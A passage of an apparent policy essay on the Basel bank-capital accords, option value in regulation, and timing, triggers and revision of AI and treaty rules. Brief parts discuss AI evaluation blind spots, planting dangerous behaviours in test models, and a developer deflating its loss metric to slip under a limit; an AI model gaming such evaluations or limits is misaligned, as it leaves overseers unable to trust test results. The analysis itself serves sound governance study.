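A mortgage security entitles its owner to some of the payments on a pool of home loans. A bank that kept $100 of mortgages needed $4 of capital. If it instead sold the loans to a separate company that turned them into securities, then bought $100 of the top-rated securities, it needed only $1.60. Owners of those securities had real protection because they were first in line for the homeowners' payments, but they still depended on the same kind of borrower. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, calculates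 that the capital behind one $1,000 mortgage could support $2,500 of securities.

The 1988 accord created only part of this incentive. US regulators separately let banks use credit ratings to set the capital they held against securities, and the second accord, Basel II, later allowed this internationally.

Under the first accord, banks found it even cheaper to set up a company that bought mortgage securities with short-term borrowing, and to guarantee its debts. The guarantee required less than a fifth of the capital that the bank would have needed to hold the loans on its own books. In January 2007, companies sponsored by commercial banks had borrowed $714 billion in dollars this way. Banks from outside the United States sponsored $412 billion of that, so American house prices had become a problem for them too.

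### Letting banks use their own models

The first accord's categories were crude. A loan to a large, profitable company needed as much capital as a loan to a struggling one, which encouraged banks to make the riskier loan at a higher interest rate. The accord also covered only the risk that borrowers would not repay. In 1996 the committee added rules for losses on traded assets and allowed banks to calculate those losses with their own models if supervisors approved.

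The models estimated *value at risk* (VaR), the loss that a bank should have only a small chance of exceeding over a set period. A bank with a one-day VaR of $1 million at the 99 percent level expects to lose more than $1 million on about one trading day in 100. The 1996 rules used the 99 percent level over ten trading days and generally required banks to hold capital of at least three times the resulting VaR.

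VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst days will be. In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) pointed out that VaR can be $1 million whether the largest possible loss is $1.1 million or $100 million.

VaR can also make a combination of assets look riskier or safer than it is. Suppose two unrelated bonds each have a 0.9 percent chance of losing 100. Each has a VaR of zero at the 99 percent level, because the chance of a loss is below 1 percent. The chance that at least one bond fails is about 1.8 percent, so a bank that owns both has a VaR of 100, while a supervisor who added up the separate figures would get zero.

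Basel II, which the committee completed in 2004, let large banks also use their own estimates of whether borrowers would repay. Other banks could use weights based on credit ratings. According to *Basel 2 at a Time of Financial Peril* (Cornford, 2008), the accord covered credit, market and operational risk and allowed several approaches. Operational risk includes fraud and failed computer systems. The committee had published its first draft in 1999, and the United States was still moving to the new rules when the crisis began.

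### How similar models make everyone sell

VaR models estimate future losses largely from recent price changes. This works reasonably well for one bank in a calm market, but it can fail when many banks respond to the same prices.

Suppose ten banks each own 100 of the same bond, and each may have a VaR of no more than 2. The models estimate the VaR at 2 percent of the bond's value, so every bank is exactly at its limit. Bad news then makes the price less stable, and the estimate rises to 2.5 percent. Each bank can now own only 80, so each sells 20, for a total of 200. With so many sellers and few buyers, the price falls sharply. The fall raises the estimate to 3 percent, so each bank can own only about 67, and all ten have to sell again.

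If only one bank had used this limit, it could have sold 20 to the other nine with little effect on the price. The limit is sensible for each bank, but it is safe only while most other banks don't use it.

Daníelsson and colleagues compared the mistake to treating market risk like the weather, which forecasts don't affect. A bank that predicts falling prices and sells helps to push them down. In the simulations they cite, VaR rules made prices fall further after a shock and take longer to recover. The rules also restricted the bolder investors who would otherwise have bought when others were selling, so a market could collapse that would have survived without the rules.

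Their real-world examples involve similar trading strategies more than capital rules. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, as banks and hedge funds that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to close those trades at the same time. In the stock market crash of 1987, many investors were using the same technique to limit losses, which required them to sell as prices fell. The crash came a year before the first Basel accord, so common rules are not the only thing that can make everyone sell at once.

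### The warnings before 2007

The economist Avinash Persaud described this danger in a 2000 essay, *Sending the Herd Off the Cliff Edge*. He argued that banks with similar risk limits would tend to buy the same assets and then have to sell them at the same time. Daníelsson and colleagues, including Charles Goodhart, after whom Goodhart's law is named, submitted their response the following May, when the committee asked for comments on Basel II.

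They warned that VaR models underestimated the chance of several assets losing value together, and that credit ratings were inconsistent and hard to check. They also expected the new rules to encourage too much lending in booms and too little in recessions. Their introduction ended, "Reconsider before it is too late." Danielsson (2003) repeated the warning that Basel II could make both individual banks and the whole system riskier. Taylor and Goodhart (2004), in *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system*, again warned of the risk of larger economic swings.

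The committee kept both the models and the ratings. Its critics had identified the mechanism several years in advance, but they did not predict a crash in American mortgages, and much of their evidence came from theory and simulations. They also praised the aim of matching capital more closely to risk. A regulator could reasonably have thought that the new rules, even if flawed, would improve on the crude weights of 1988.

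### What the crisis revealed about the measurements

In July 2007 Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, raised its interim dividend by about 30 percent because Basel II would allow it to hold less capital. That September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The immediate problem was that other institutions had stopped lending to it, a risk that capital ratios are not meant to measure. But supervisors had just agreed that the bank needed less protection against losses.

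A run by short-term lenders also started the wider crisis. As American borrowers began to default, lenders could not tell which institutions owned the bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing loans to many of them. Banks then had to sell assets to raise cash. Romano argues that VaR models made these sales worse by leading banks with similar assets to sell at the same time.

The earlier table shows why the official capital ratios were poor warnings. Two banks with 8 units of capital each could report the same 8 percent ratio, even if one owned 100 units of business loans and the other owned 500 units of top-rated mortgage securities. If their assets lost 2 percent of their value, the first bank would lose a quarter of its capital and the second would be insolvent.

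*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech given at a central bankers' conference in August 2012, compared the pre-crisis figures of large international banks that later failed with those of banks that survived. The simplest measure, capital divided by total assets without risk weights, separated the two groups better than the official risk-weighted ratio. Haldane and Madouros, both from the Bank of England, thought a complicated rule can fit past data too closely and then do badly when conditions change. The title refers to a dog's ability to catch a frisbee by following a simple rule, without knowing any physics.

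This result is partly specific to the financial crisis, in which the worst losses came from assets with low risk weights. A simple ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank that has to meet only this ratio has a reason to choose the risky loan. If regulators had relied on the ratio before 2007, banks would have adapted to it, and it might have predicted failure less well. Basel III, the accord that followed the crisis, keeps the risk weights and uses a simple ratio as a backstop.

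The Basel Committee (2013) also tested the models by asking 15 international banks to calculate the risk of identical hypothetical portfolios. The results varied considerably, and for some measures one bank's answer was 3 percent of the median and another's was more than 2,500 percent, according to *Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review*. Central Bank News reported that national supervisors' restrictions explained about a quarter of the variation. In a second study that year, the Basel Committee found that banks generally disagreed more about complicated positions. It cautioned that hypothetical portfolios show how much results could vary, which may differ from how much they vary in practice.

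The banks' models gave very different answers, but their similarities could still have led the banks to sell together and fail. The likely explanation is that the banks disagreed about the level of risk but reacted to the same changes in it, just as two thermometers can differ by ten degrees and still rise together on a hot day. The accords had therefore made banks respond in similar ways without making their reported figures comparable, and comparability was one of the main benefits regulators wanted from a common standard.

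### Romano's case for different rules

Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that uniform rules helped turn an American mortgage crisis into a global one. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (Romano, 2014), she proposes letting countries depart from the Basel rules under supervision. If regulators in different countries gave banks different incentives, a mistake in one set of rules would be less likely to bring down banks everywhere.

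In her 2019 paper, she adds that banks owned more mortgage securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, and that their holdings were more concentrated. The large financial institutions that failed outside the United States were also banks under the Basel rules. She concludes that investors without the capital incentive mostly didn't find the securities attractive. This comparison is suggestive, but banks differ from pension funds in other ways. They already specialised in mortgages, could borrow cheaply for short periods, and held some of the securities only because they had not yet sold them.

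Romano accepts that the low risk weight for mortgages was plausible in the 1980s, when lenders mostly chose borrowers with good credit. Governments on the committee also wanted to protect home lending. By the mid-2000s lenders were making many subprime loans to people with poor credit, assuming that house prices would keep rising. Securities backed by these loans received top ratings, so banks had to hold little capital against them.

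She partly blames the difficulty of revising a standard that needs agreement among many countries. But she acknowledges that US regulators could have raised their own requirements at any time. They didn't, because politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes and many economists thought it was better to clean up after a bubble than to burst it. A more flexible accord would not have removed those reasons.

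Under her proposal, a country would submit its planned departure for review by other members of the Basel system. If they approved it, they would monitor its effects on the global financial system and withdraw permission if it increased the risk of a wider crisis. For example, a country might replace risk weights with a simple capital ratio and require banks to issue subordinated debt, bonds whose owners are repaid only after other creditors. Regulators could then compare the results in different countries.

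Romano also wants experiments within countries. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended a restriction on short selling, or betting that a share price will fall, for randomly selected companies. The harm that company managers had predicted did not appear, and the SEC changed the rule.

Romano's own argument raises a difficulty for the peer review. She cites a survey that found ten definitions of systemic risk and 31 ways to measure it, and doubts that any of them will predict the next crisis. The reviewers would therefore have no reliable way to tell whether a departure was making the system riskier. They would probably also share many of the assumptions behind the existing rules. The short-selling experiment worked because share prices respond every day, whereas regulators might have to wait decades for a crisis to show the results of a banking experiment.

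### How strong are the replies?

Defenders of the accords can point out that they were never legally binding. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* describes them as soft law, which takes effect only when countries adopt it in their own rules. The committee also revised the accords in 1996 and 2004, and several times after the crisis, without the formal amendments a treaty would need.

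This reply shows that the rules were not legally locked in. But many countries adopted them anyway, because their banks might otherwise have had trouble doing business abroad. An international body can also revise a rule often without correcting its central mistake. The changes of 1996 and 2004 gave more influence to the models that critics distrusted.

Another reply is that the crisis also ruined firms outside the accords. AIG, an insurer that needed a government rescue, is a better example than the US investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, because in 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks calculate their capital with methods based on Basel II.

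Banks also have reasons to behave alike without any common rules. *Appreciating diversity* summarises three that Goodhart and the economist Wolf Wagner identified. Governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, no bank pays for the danger it adds to the system, and people tend to follow the herd. A manager who loses money when everyone else does is also less likely to be fired. These reasons weaken Romano's claim about the cause of the crisis, but they may strengthen her case for intervention, because banks left alone would not become diverse. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) criticise Basel III for ignoring the problem.

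Canada is a useful comparison because its banks followed the same accords and none of them failed. Canadian regulators also capped each bank's total assets relative to its capital. This cap is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the United States had a similar one for its commercial banks and several still needed rescuing. Canada's more cautious mortgage lending probably mattered too.

The most serious objection to regulatory diversity is that countries may compete by lowering their standards. A country with looser rules for its banks helps them win business, while other countries share the cost if those banks fail. Romano's peer review is meant to prevent this, but governments can depart from the accords without asking permission, and some are now doing so.

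### Basel III in 2026

The committee agreed on most of the last Basel III reforms in December 2017, finished the rules for trading risk in January 2019, and wanted countries to apply them all from January 2023. One reform, the output floor, limits how far a bank can use its own models to lower its required capital. According to the Basel Committee, by the end of September 2025 the floor and the new rules on credit and operational risk were in effect in about 80 percent of member jurisdictions, but the rules on trading risk were in effect in less than 40 percent. Only about a third of jurisdictions had adopted everything (*Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*).

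The United States still has not finished implementing Basel III. In 2023 its regulators proposed changes that would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent at the affected banks. A 2024 version would have raised them by 9 percent at the largest banks (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). In March 2026 regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued a new one, which aims to reduce the capital large banks must hold (Reuters, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

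Europe is reacting to the American changes. In June the European Commission postponed its rules on trading risk from January 2027 until the end of 2029. EU governments or Parliament had six months to veto the delay. The financial services commissioner said that European banks must be able to compete "on equal terms" (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). Wilkes (2026) reports in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission also plans permanent changes to keep up with the United States. US regulators have rejected the output floor, and Wilkes (2026) says in *Europe’s next chore* that this leaves the EU with difficult decisions.

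These differences are not the kind of diversity Romano wants, because nobody has peer-reviewed them and the EU is changing its rules partly to match its competitor. Lower requirements aren't necessarily a mistake, since critics thought the American rules were stricter and more complicated than Basel required (Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026)). But if the main economies relax the same rules for competitive reasons, their banks could again become vulnerable at the same time.

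Capital rules also continue to influence what banks own. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expects the American proposal to bring banks back into home lending by making it more profitable. Even so, the common system may survive. Christie, in *Basel Under Siege*, thinks its technical nature and slow timetable help it withstand political pressure.

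### What carries over to AI testing

A common AI test could create a shared blind spot, much as common risk weights did. If the test misses a dangerous behaviour, every developer can pass it honestly, and every government that relies on it will be falsely reassured. This could happen without a binding treaty, as it did with the Basel accords.

But giving each country or company a different test is not always the answer. Suppose ten AI models all have the same dangerous behaviour, and any given test has a one in ten chance of missing it. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the chances are:

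| Testing arrangement | At least one dangerous model passes | All ten pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shared test | 10% | 10% |
| A different test for each model | 65% | One in 10 billion |
| Two different tests for every model | 1% | 1% |

A country can usually cope with one failed bank much more easily than ten, so using different rules for different banks may be worthwhile even if it makes at least one failure more likely. The same reasoning applies to an AI fault that shuts down hospital software, because hospitals with other models could keep working. But if one dangerous model could cause a catastrophe by itself, using different tests for different models would make things worse. It would be safer to test every model in several different ways. Two tests would help less than the table suggests, because evaluators read the same research and overlook some of the same things.

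The selling loop mostly doesn't apply to AI, because AI developers do not hold one another's assets. A bank that sells bonds in a hurry reduces the value of every other bank's bonds, but a model that fails a test doesn't make rival models more dangerous, and their developers may learn about a flaw in time to fix it. The nearest equivalent would be regulators finding a flaw in many models at once and ordering companies to withdraw them all, which could disrupt every service that relied on them.

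Romano's proposal might work better for AI tests than for banks. If a country wanted to replace the common test, reviewers could run both tests on the same models and compare the results within weeks, much as the Basel Committee compared banks' calculations on identical portfolios. They could also plant dangerous behaviours in experimental models to see which test finds more of them, although this would not reveal dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

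## When to commit: option value with two kinds of irreversibility

A government that expects better evidence soon has a reason to put off any decision it can't reverse. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*. The idea is harder to apply to AI because a treaty and a technology can both be difficult to reverse.

### Why an open choice is worth something

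Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for decisions about developing natural areas, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Suppose a government can build a dam that would flood a forest. The dam would be worth 10 in the first period and 60 afterwards. The forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth nothing or 100, and biologists will know which after the first period.

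| Plan | If the forest is worth nothing | If the forest is worth 100 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Never build | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Wait, then decide | 60 | 100 | 80 |

A government that compared only the two permanent plans would build the dam. Waiting is better than either, because it costs 10 in lost electricity but lets the government save the forest if the forest proves valuable. Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average, here 50, choose the irreversible option too often. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since this government cares only about averages.

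The same reasoning seems to favour controlling pollution early, because emitting a gas that stays in the air for centuries is as hard to undo as flooding a forest. But a company that buys expensive equipment to control the gas can't get its money back if the gas turns out to be harmless.

Economists studied this complication for climate policy in the 1990s. In Charles Kolstad's simulations, money sunk in control equipment mattered more than the persistence of the gas, because a country that had emitted too much could usually compensate by emitting less later. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed that the prospect of learning more doesn't always justify lower emissions now, even if nobody can remove the gas. In 2000 Robert Pindyck analysed the sunk costs of a policy together with the "sunk benefits" of the damage it prevents. Sunk costs favour waiting and sunk benefits favour acting, so a government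 can't decide on the basis of uncertainty alone and also has to compare how hard the two mistakes would be to correct.

### A model with two possible mistakes

A small model with invented numbers illustrates this comparison. A government decides now whether to adopt a rule on AI. The technology is harmful with probability *p*, and everyone learns the truth after the first period. The government can then remove a rule it didn't need or adopt one it should have had. Losses are relative to what a government that knew the truth would have done, so the right choice has zero loss.

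cost of acting if the technology is harmless: A = c + min(K, C)

cost of waiting if the technology is harmful: B = h + min(E, H)

An unnecessary rule costs *c* = 10 in the first period. The government then either pays the revision cost *K* to remove the rule or keeps it and loses *C* = 50, whichever is cheaper. If the government waits and the technology is harmful, people suffer harm of *h* = 20 in the first period. After that, society either pays *E* to control the now-entrenched technology or suffers further harm of *H* = 200.

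Acting is a mistake only if the technology is harmless, so the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × A. The expected loss from waiting is p × B. The government should therefore act when p is greater than A / (A + B).

| Revision cost K | Cost of late control E | A | B | Act if the probability of harm is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 60 | 15 | 80 | 16% |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 43% |
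| 60 | 200 | 60 | 220 | 21% |
| 5 | 200 | 15 | 220 | 6% |

Consider a government whose evidence puts the probability of harm at 30 percent in each of three cases. If revising the rule would cost 5 and controlling the technology later would cost 60, acting now costs 10.5 on average and waiting costs 24, so the government should act. If the rule is a treaty that would cost 60 to revise, acting costs 42 on average, so the government should wait. But if the technology will also become so entrenched that controlling it later would cost 200, waiting costs 66 on average, and the government should act even though the treaty is just as hard to revise.

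If revising an unnecessary rule costs 60 (K) and keeping it would cost another 50, the government keeps the rule even though it knows the rule is useless. This is lock-in, and raising K to 600 would make no difference. Similarly, if late control costs 200 (E), it costs as much as the harm it would prevent. At these costs, the break-even probability is the same as if the evidence never arrived, because nobody could gain by acting on it.

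The table also shows that easier revision lowers the break-even probability. When E is 60, cutting K from 60 to 5 lowers it from 43 to 16 percent. A law that one parliament can amend therefore needs much weaker evidence than a treaty that many governments would have to renegotiate, though better revision procedures could narrow the difference.

Nobody has measured K or E for AI. People who think companies and public services are adopting AI slowly should expect a lower E and be more willing to wait. The model can't settle how fast adoption is, but it shows why two people with the same view of the danger might reasonably want different policies.

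### What the arithmetic leaves out

A rule may fail to stop the harm it targets. If it prevents only half the cost of waiting, the break-even probability becomes A / (A + B/2). With K and E both at 60, that probability rises from 43 to 60 percent. An AI compute threshold set in the wrong place, for example, can be hard to revise and still miss the dangerous models. A rule could also be worse than no rule if it gives people false confidence.

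The model also assumes that everyone learns the truth whatever the government does. Suppose K is 5 and E is 60, but the rule is a ban that prevents anyone from discovering that the technology is harmless. The ban then stays in place, A rises from 15 to 60, and the break-even probability rises from 16 to 43 percent. If instead the rule requires companies to report accidents, and nobody would learn about the harm without those reports, B rises to 220 and the break-even probability falls to about 6 percent. The case for acting early therefore depends heavily on whether a rule produces evidence or prevents it.

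A catastrophe could leave nobody able to use what they learned, which would rule out later control and make E irrelevant. With H at 10,000 and A at 60, a government should act if the probability exceeds about 0.6 percent. This favours early action very strongly, provided the rule would prevent the catastrophe. But the answer depends almost entirely on the value chosen for H and on a small probability that nobody can estimate well.

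### Economic models of AI regulation

Economists have studied the timing question with more elaborate models, and their advice conflicts. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors that can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. The paper gives the example of secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

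In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. Suppose that chance starts at 20 percent, and that if a disaster is coming, it takes ten years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, ten quiet years reduce the chance to about 8 percent, and 20 reduce it to about 3 percent. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least damage, then in others as confidence grows. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

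Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in a new technology can justify adopting it more slowly. A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology in a disaster. Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year in one sector and the new one produces 150, but after a disaster the new one would do 300 of damage a year. The chance of a disaster that traps the sector is 0.5 percent a year. The planner discounts the future at 5 percent a year, and the old technology grows by 1 percent a year.

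| Growth of the new technology | Total loss if trapped | Expected loss this year | Gain this year | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% a year | 7,500 | 37.5 | 50 | Switch |
| 4% a year | 17,500 | 87.5 | 50 | Wait |

The loss more than doubles because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. In the early years, this effect can be weaker than the ordinary advantage of a technology that is quickly pulling ahead of its rival, but it eventually outweighs that advantage.

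In this model, firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If that is impractical, it can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. All these policies need regular adjustment as people learn, and Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can adjust them at no cost. In the two-period model's terms, E is often high and K is zero, which helps explain why caution does so well.

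They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. They defend this as a reasonable simplification because people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators instead learn about harms from real use, delay also postpones the evidence, and faster adoption is generally better. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disrupted education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

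A limited trial can reveal a technology's faults before everyone uses it. If something goes wrong once in every 1,000 uses, a trial of 3,000 uses has a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one case. This fits Gans's advice in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) to run more small experiments while the damage is still containable, instead of pausing development. But having the same chance of detecting a fault that occurs once in a million uses would take a trial of about three million, and a small trial may never reveal harms that appear only when whole industries depend on the same model.

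Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, drop the assumption that the regulator sees the evidence. In their model, a developer learns privately whether its technology is dangerous, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. The developer also wants to take the research further than the regulator does, and research is irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome across all the ways the developer might learn.

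The answer is a fixed fee for doing risky research and a hard limit on how far it can go. Below the limit, doing more research doesn't raise the fee, so the policy doesn't distort how the developer responds to new information. If the developer learns something bad enough to make it stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose the developer and the public would each gain 100 from a safe technology, but the public would lose 500 from a harmful one and the developer only 50. It is in the developer's interest to continue unless the probability of harm is above 67 percent, but the public would want it to stop above 17 percent. If a few years without incident lower the estimate from 60 to 40 percent, the developer becomes more confident and continues, although 40 percent is still far too high for the public.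 Without a hard limit, the worst-case losses can be arbitrarily large.

A regulator that is also learning can move the limit, but Koh and Sanguanmoo would have it do so only when its own beliefs change, not merely because a developer offers assurances. This makes the regulator's expertise very important and again assumes that the regulator can change the rule easily.

The models differ mainly in their assumptions about where evidence comes from and who has it, so they suit different uses of AI. Gans's argument fits school software or customer service fairly well, because problems show up in use and are often small enough to fix. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is closer to frontier development, where a company may know about a dangerous result months before anyone else. But their hard limit is difficult to apply there because regulators have no fully satisfactory measure of how far development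 has gone.

### Promises that wait for a trigger

Governments and companies can also make if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated event occurs, such as delaying a model's release if tests show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The parties give up little if the danger never appears, and late control should be easier if it does, because they have already agreed what to do.

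In the two-period model, with K and E both at 60 and a 30 percent chance of harm, the average loss is 42 from acting and 24 from waiting. A commitment that reduced E to 20 would cut the average loss from waiting to 12. With a trigger that failed half the time, the loss would be 18 if governments then fell back on ordinary late control. If they relied on the trigger so completely that a failure meant no control at all, the loss would be 39, much worse than the 24 with no commitment. A trigger is therefore useful only if somebody keeps watching for dangers that it misses.

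*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a commitment of this type, in which AI companies would adopt "common limits" on pretraining loss. A company that reached a limit could go past it only after a concrete milestone, such as the development of a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, though he doesn't know what they will be. He did not propose a specific number as the first limit. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI's models would pass through a range that wide in about seven weeks, down from about 11 months at the earlier rate, so a committee that met twice a year could miss the whole range.

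Loss has some support as a trigger. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers it "a natural metric to track" and to use in limits. A colleague of Cotra's, speaking personally, thought it much better than compute alone. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, so outsiders can now follow the trend at two leading companies.

Comparing the two companies is harder. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average error per piece. For example, a total error of 100 averages 1.0 per piece over 100 pieces, but 0.8 over 125. A limit of 0.9 would stop only one of the companies, although their models predicted the text equally well. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy and that they had not yet made a specific proposal.

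In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised more basic objections. A developer could probably make its loss look worse while hardly affecting the abilities it cares about. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods during the pause, so capabilities could jump as soon as it ended or another country stole the methods. And nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Davidmanheim thought loss was harder to manipulate than most measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotaged its score.

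The doubt about resuming is the most serious, because a temporary limit could become permanent. Companies that expected this would have good reason to choose a very high limit or a very easy milestone. Stein-Perlman would prefer caps on computing power or required delays before deployment, which don't depend on judging how capable or risky a particular model is.

### Treaties kept in a drawer

For governments, the trigger for committing may be a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study, that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding rules for frontier AI almost impossible at present. They expect rapid progress only when inaction becomes too damaging, and want governments to have draft treaties ready by then. Their precedent is a US-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant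 gases. A full draft existed years before governments agreed to the phase-down in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

Governments would settle the scope and main duties of such a treaty in advance, but build it from separate parts that they could adapt to the crisis. They would use existing enforcement bodies where possible. They could also agree on "red lines", meaning unacceptable kinds of AI risk. Crossing one would trigger measures such as compulsory reporting.

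There is no legal barrier to revising an unsigned draft, because it binds nobody. But having a draft ready saves only the time that governments would have spent writing it. The text of the Kyoto Protocol's Doha Amendment was finished in 2012 but took eight years to enter into force. In an emergency, measures that need no ratification would be much faster. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, for example, that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

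A crisis doesn't guarantee agreement, either. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million, yet governments created few lasting arrangements for handling the next pandemic. Wilkinson and colleagues think the response to the 2008 financial crisis went better because the harm was widely shared, experts broadly agreed on what had gone wrong, and capable institutions with enough authority already existed. By that standard, the AI incidents of July 2026 were a poor opportunity for agreement, because the best-known victim was a single company and experts disagreed about whether the cause was misaligned AI or careless security.

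In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht also recommends keeping proposals "in the drawer", but doubts that governments can agree on much beforehand. Governments' views of AI change so quickly that they would keep reopening any deal, as happened with the EU's AI Act. The Act began as technical consumer regulation. Once AI became politically important, heads of government had little reason to trust compromises that junior officials had reached with different priorities in mind.

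Leicht would therefore prepare many short proposals for narrow problems, which leaders could adopt separately in an emergency meeting. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because anger after the First World War pushed expert advice aside and the result destabilised Europe for decades. Narrow drafts reduce that danger but make it more likely that none will fit the crisis that occurs. The broader treaty that Wilkinson and colleagues propose would cover more possibilities, but governments would have to agree on its main duties in advance, which Leicht considers unrealistic.

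Under both approaches, people will suffer some harm before governments act. They are useful if the first disaster is survivable and clear enough to learn from. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities could prompt action earlier, but the evidence that it had been met would be much easier to dispute.

### Who decides when a trigger applies?

Tests for dangerous models produce false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. It will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about two thirds of the alarms will be false. A company whose model fails can reasonably argue that the test is probably wrong, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that argument.

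The developer usually has the best information and the strongest reason to say that its model is safe. Where Pachocki proposes common limits, he wants developers to commit to them but doesn't say who would judge whether a company has reached a limit or a milestone. He went further in an earlier essay. According to Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Pachocki wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. OpenAI has also promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. These statements leave a wide choice of judge, from an auditor that the company pays to an international inspector.

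Wilkinson and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes have a formal role in crises and that governments prepare emergency powers that begin automatically under defined conditions. Courts would limit those powers. An institute with access to the models is probably the best available judge of whether a technical trigger has been met, but its own government may press it to protect a national company, and rival governments may not accept its findings. An international panel would be more credible to other countries, though it could easily deadlock if the United States and China each had a veto.

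What happens during a dispute may matter as much as who settles it. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company that has reached the limit must stay there until it meets the milestone, so a dispute about the milestone prolongs the pause. A treaty kept for a crisis takes effect only once governments agree that the crisis justifies it, so a dispute prolongs inaction. As a compromise, a measurement above the limit could automatically start a short pause, perhaps 60 days, while an independent panel examined the model. A false alarm would then delay a company by two months, but the first precaution would not have to wait for agreement.

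The trigger can also be wrong. The review clause in the seabed mining treaty depended on the start of commercial production, which never came. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any AI standard to need revisiting within a year or two. Fixing a date for that review would at least ensure that someone examines a trigger that has not been met.

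## Revision procedures built into treaties

A fixed review date is of little use if governments take eight years to ratify what the review recommends. Some treaties avoid this by putting numbers and technical rules in annexes or separate articles, which the parties can change faster than the main text. These faster procedures differ mainly in whether a government can opt out of a change it opposes.

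| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | Whom it binds | Time from adoption to effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustment (ozone treaty) | Any party | The parties, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Every party | 8 to 10 months in the early 1990s |
| Tacit acceptance (ship safety convention) | Any party | Two thirds of the parties voting in a committee | Every party that doesn't object | Usually 18 to 24 months |
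| Opt-out (health regulations) | Any party, or the World Health Organization's director-general | The World Health Assembly | Every party that doesn't reject the change in time | 15 months for the 2024 amendments |
| Ratified amendment (ozone treaty) | Any party | The parties, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Only parties that ratify it | 19 to 27 months |

### How a plan to halve CFCs became a phase-out

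Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, signed in 1987, required industrialised countries to cut their consumption of five CFCs to half of the 1986 level from mid-1998. This stricter limit would take effect by default unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

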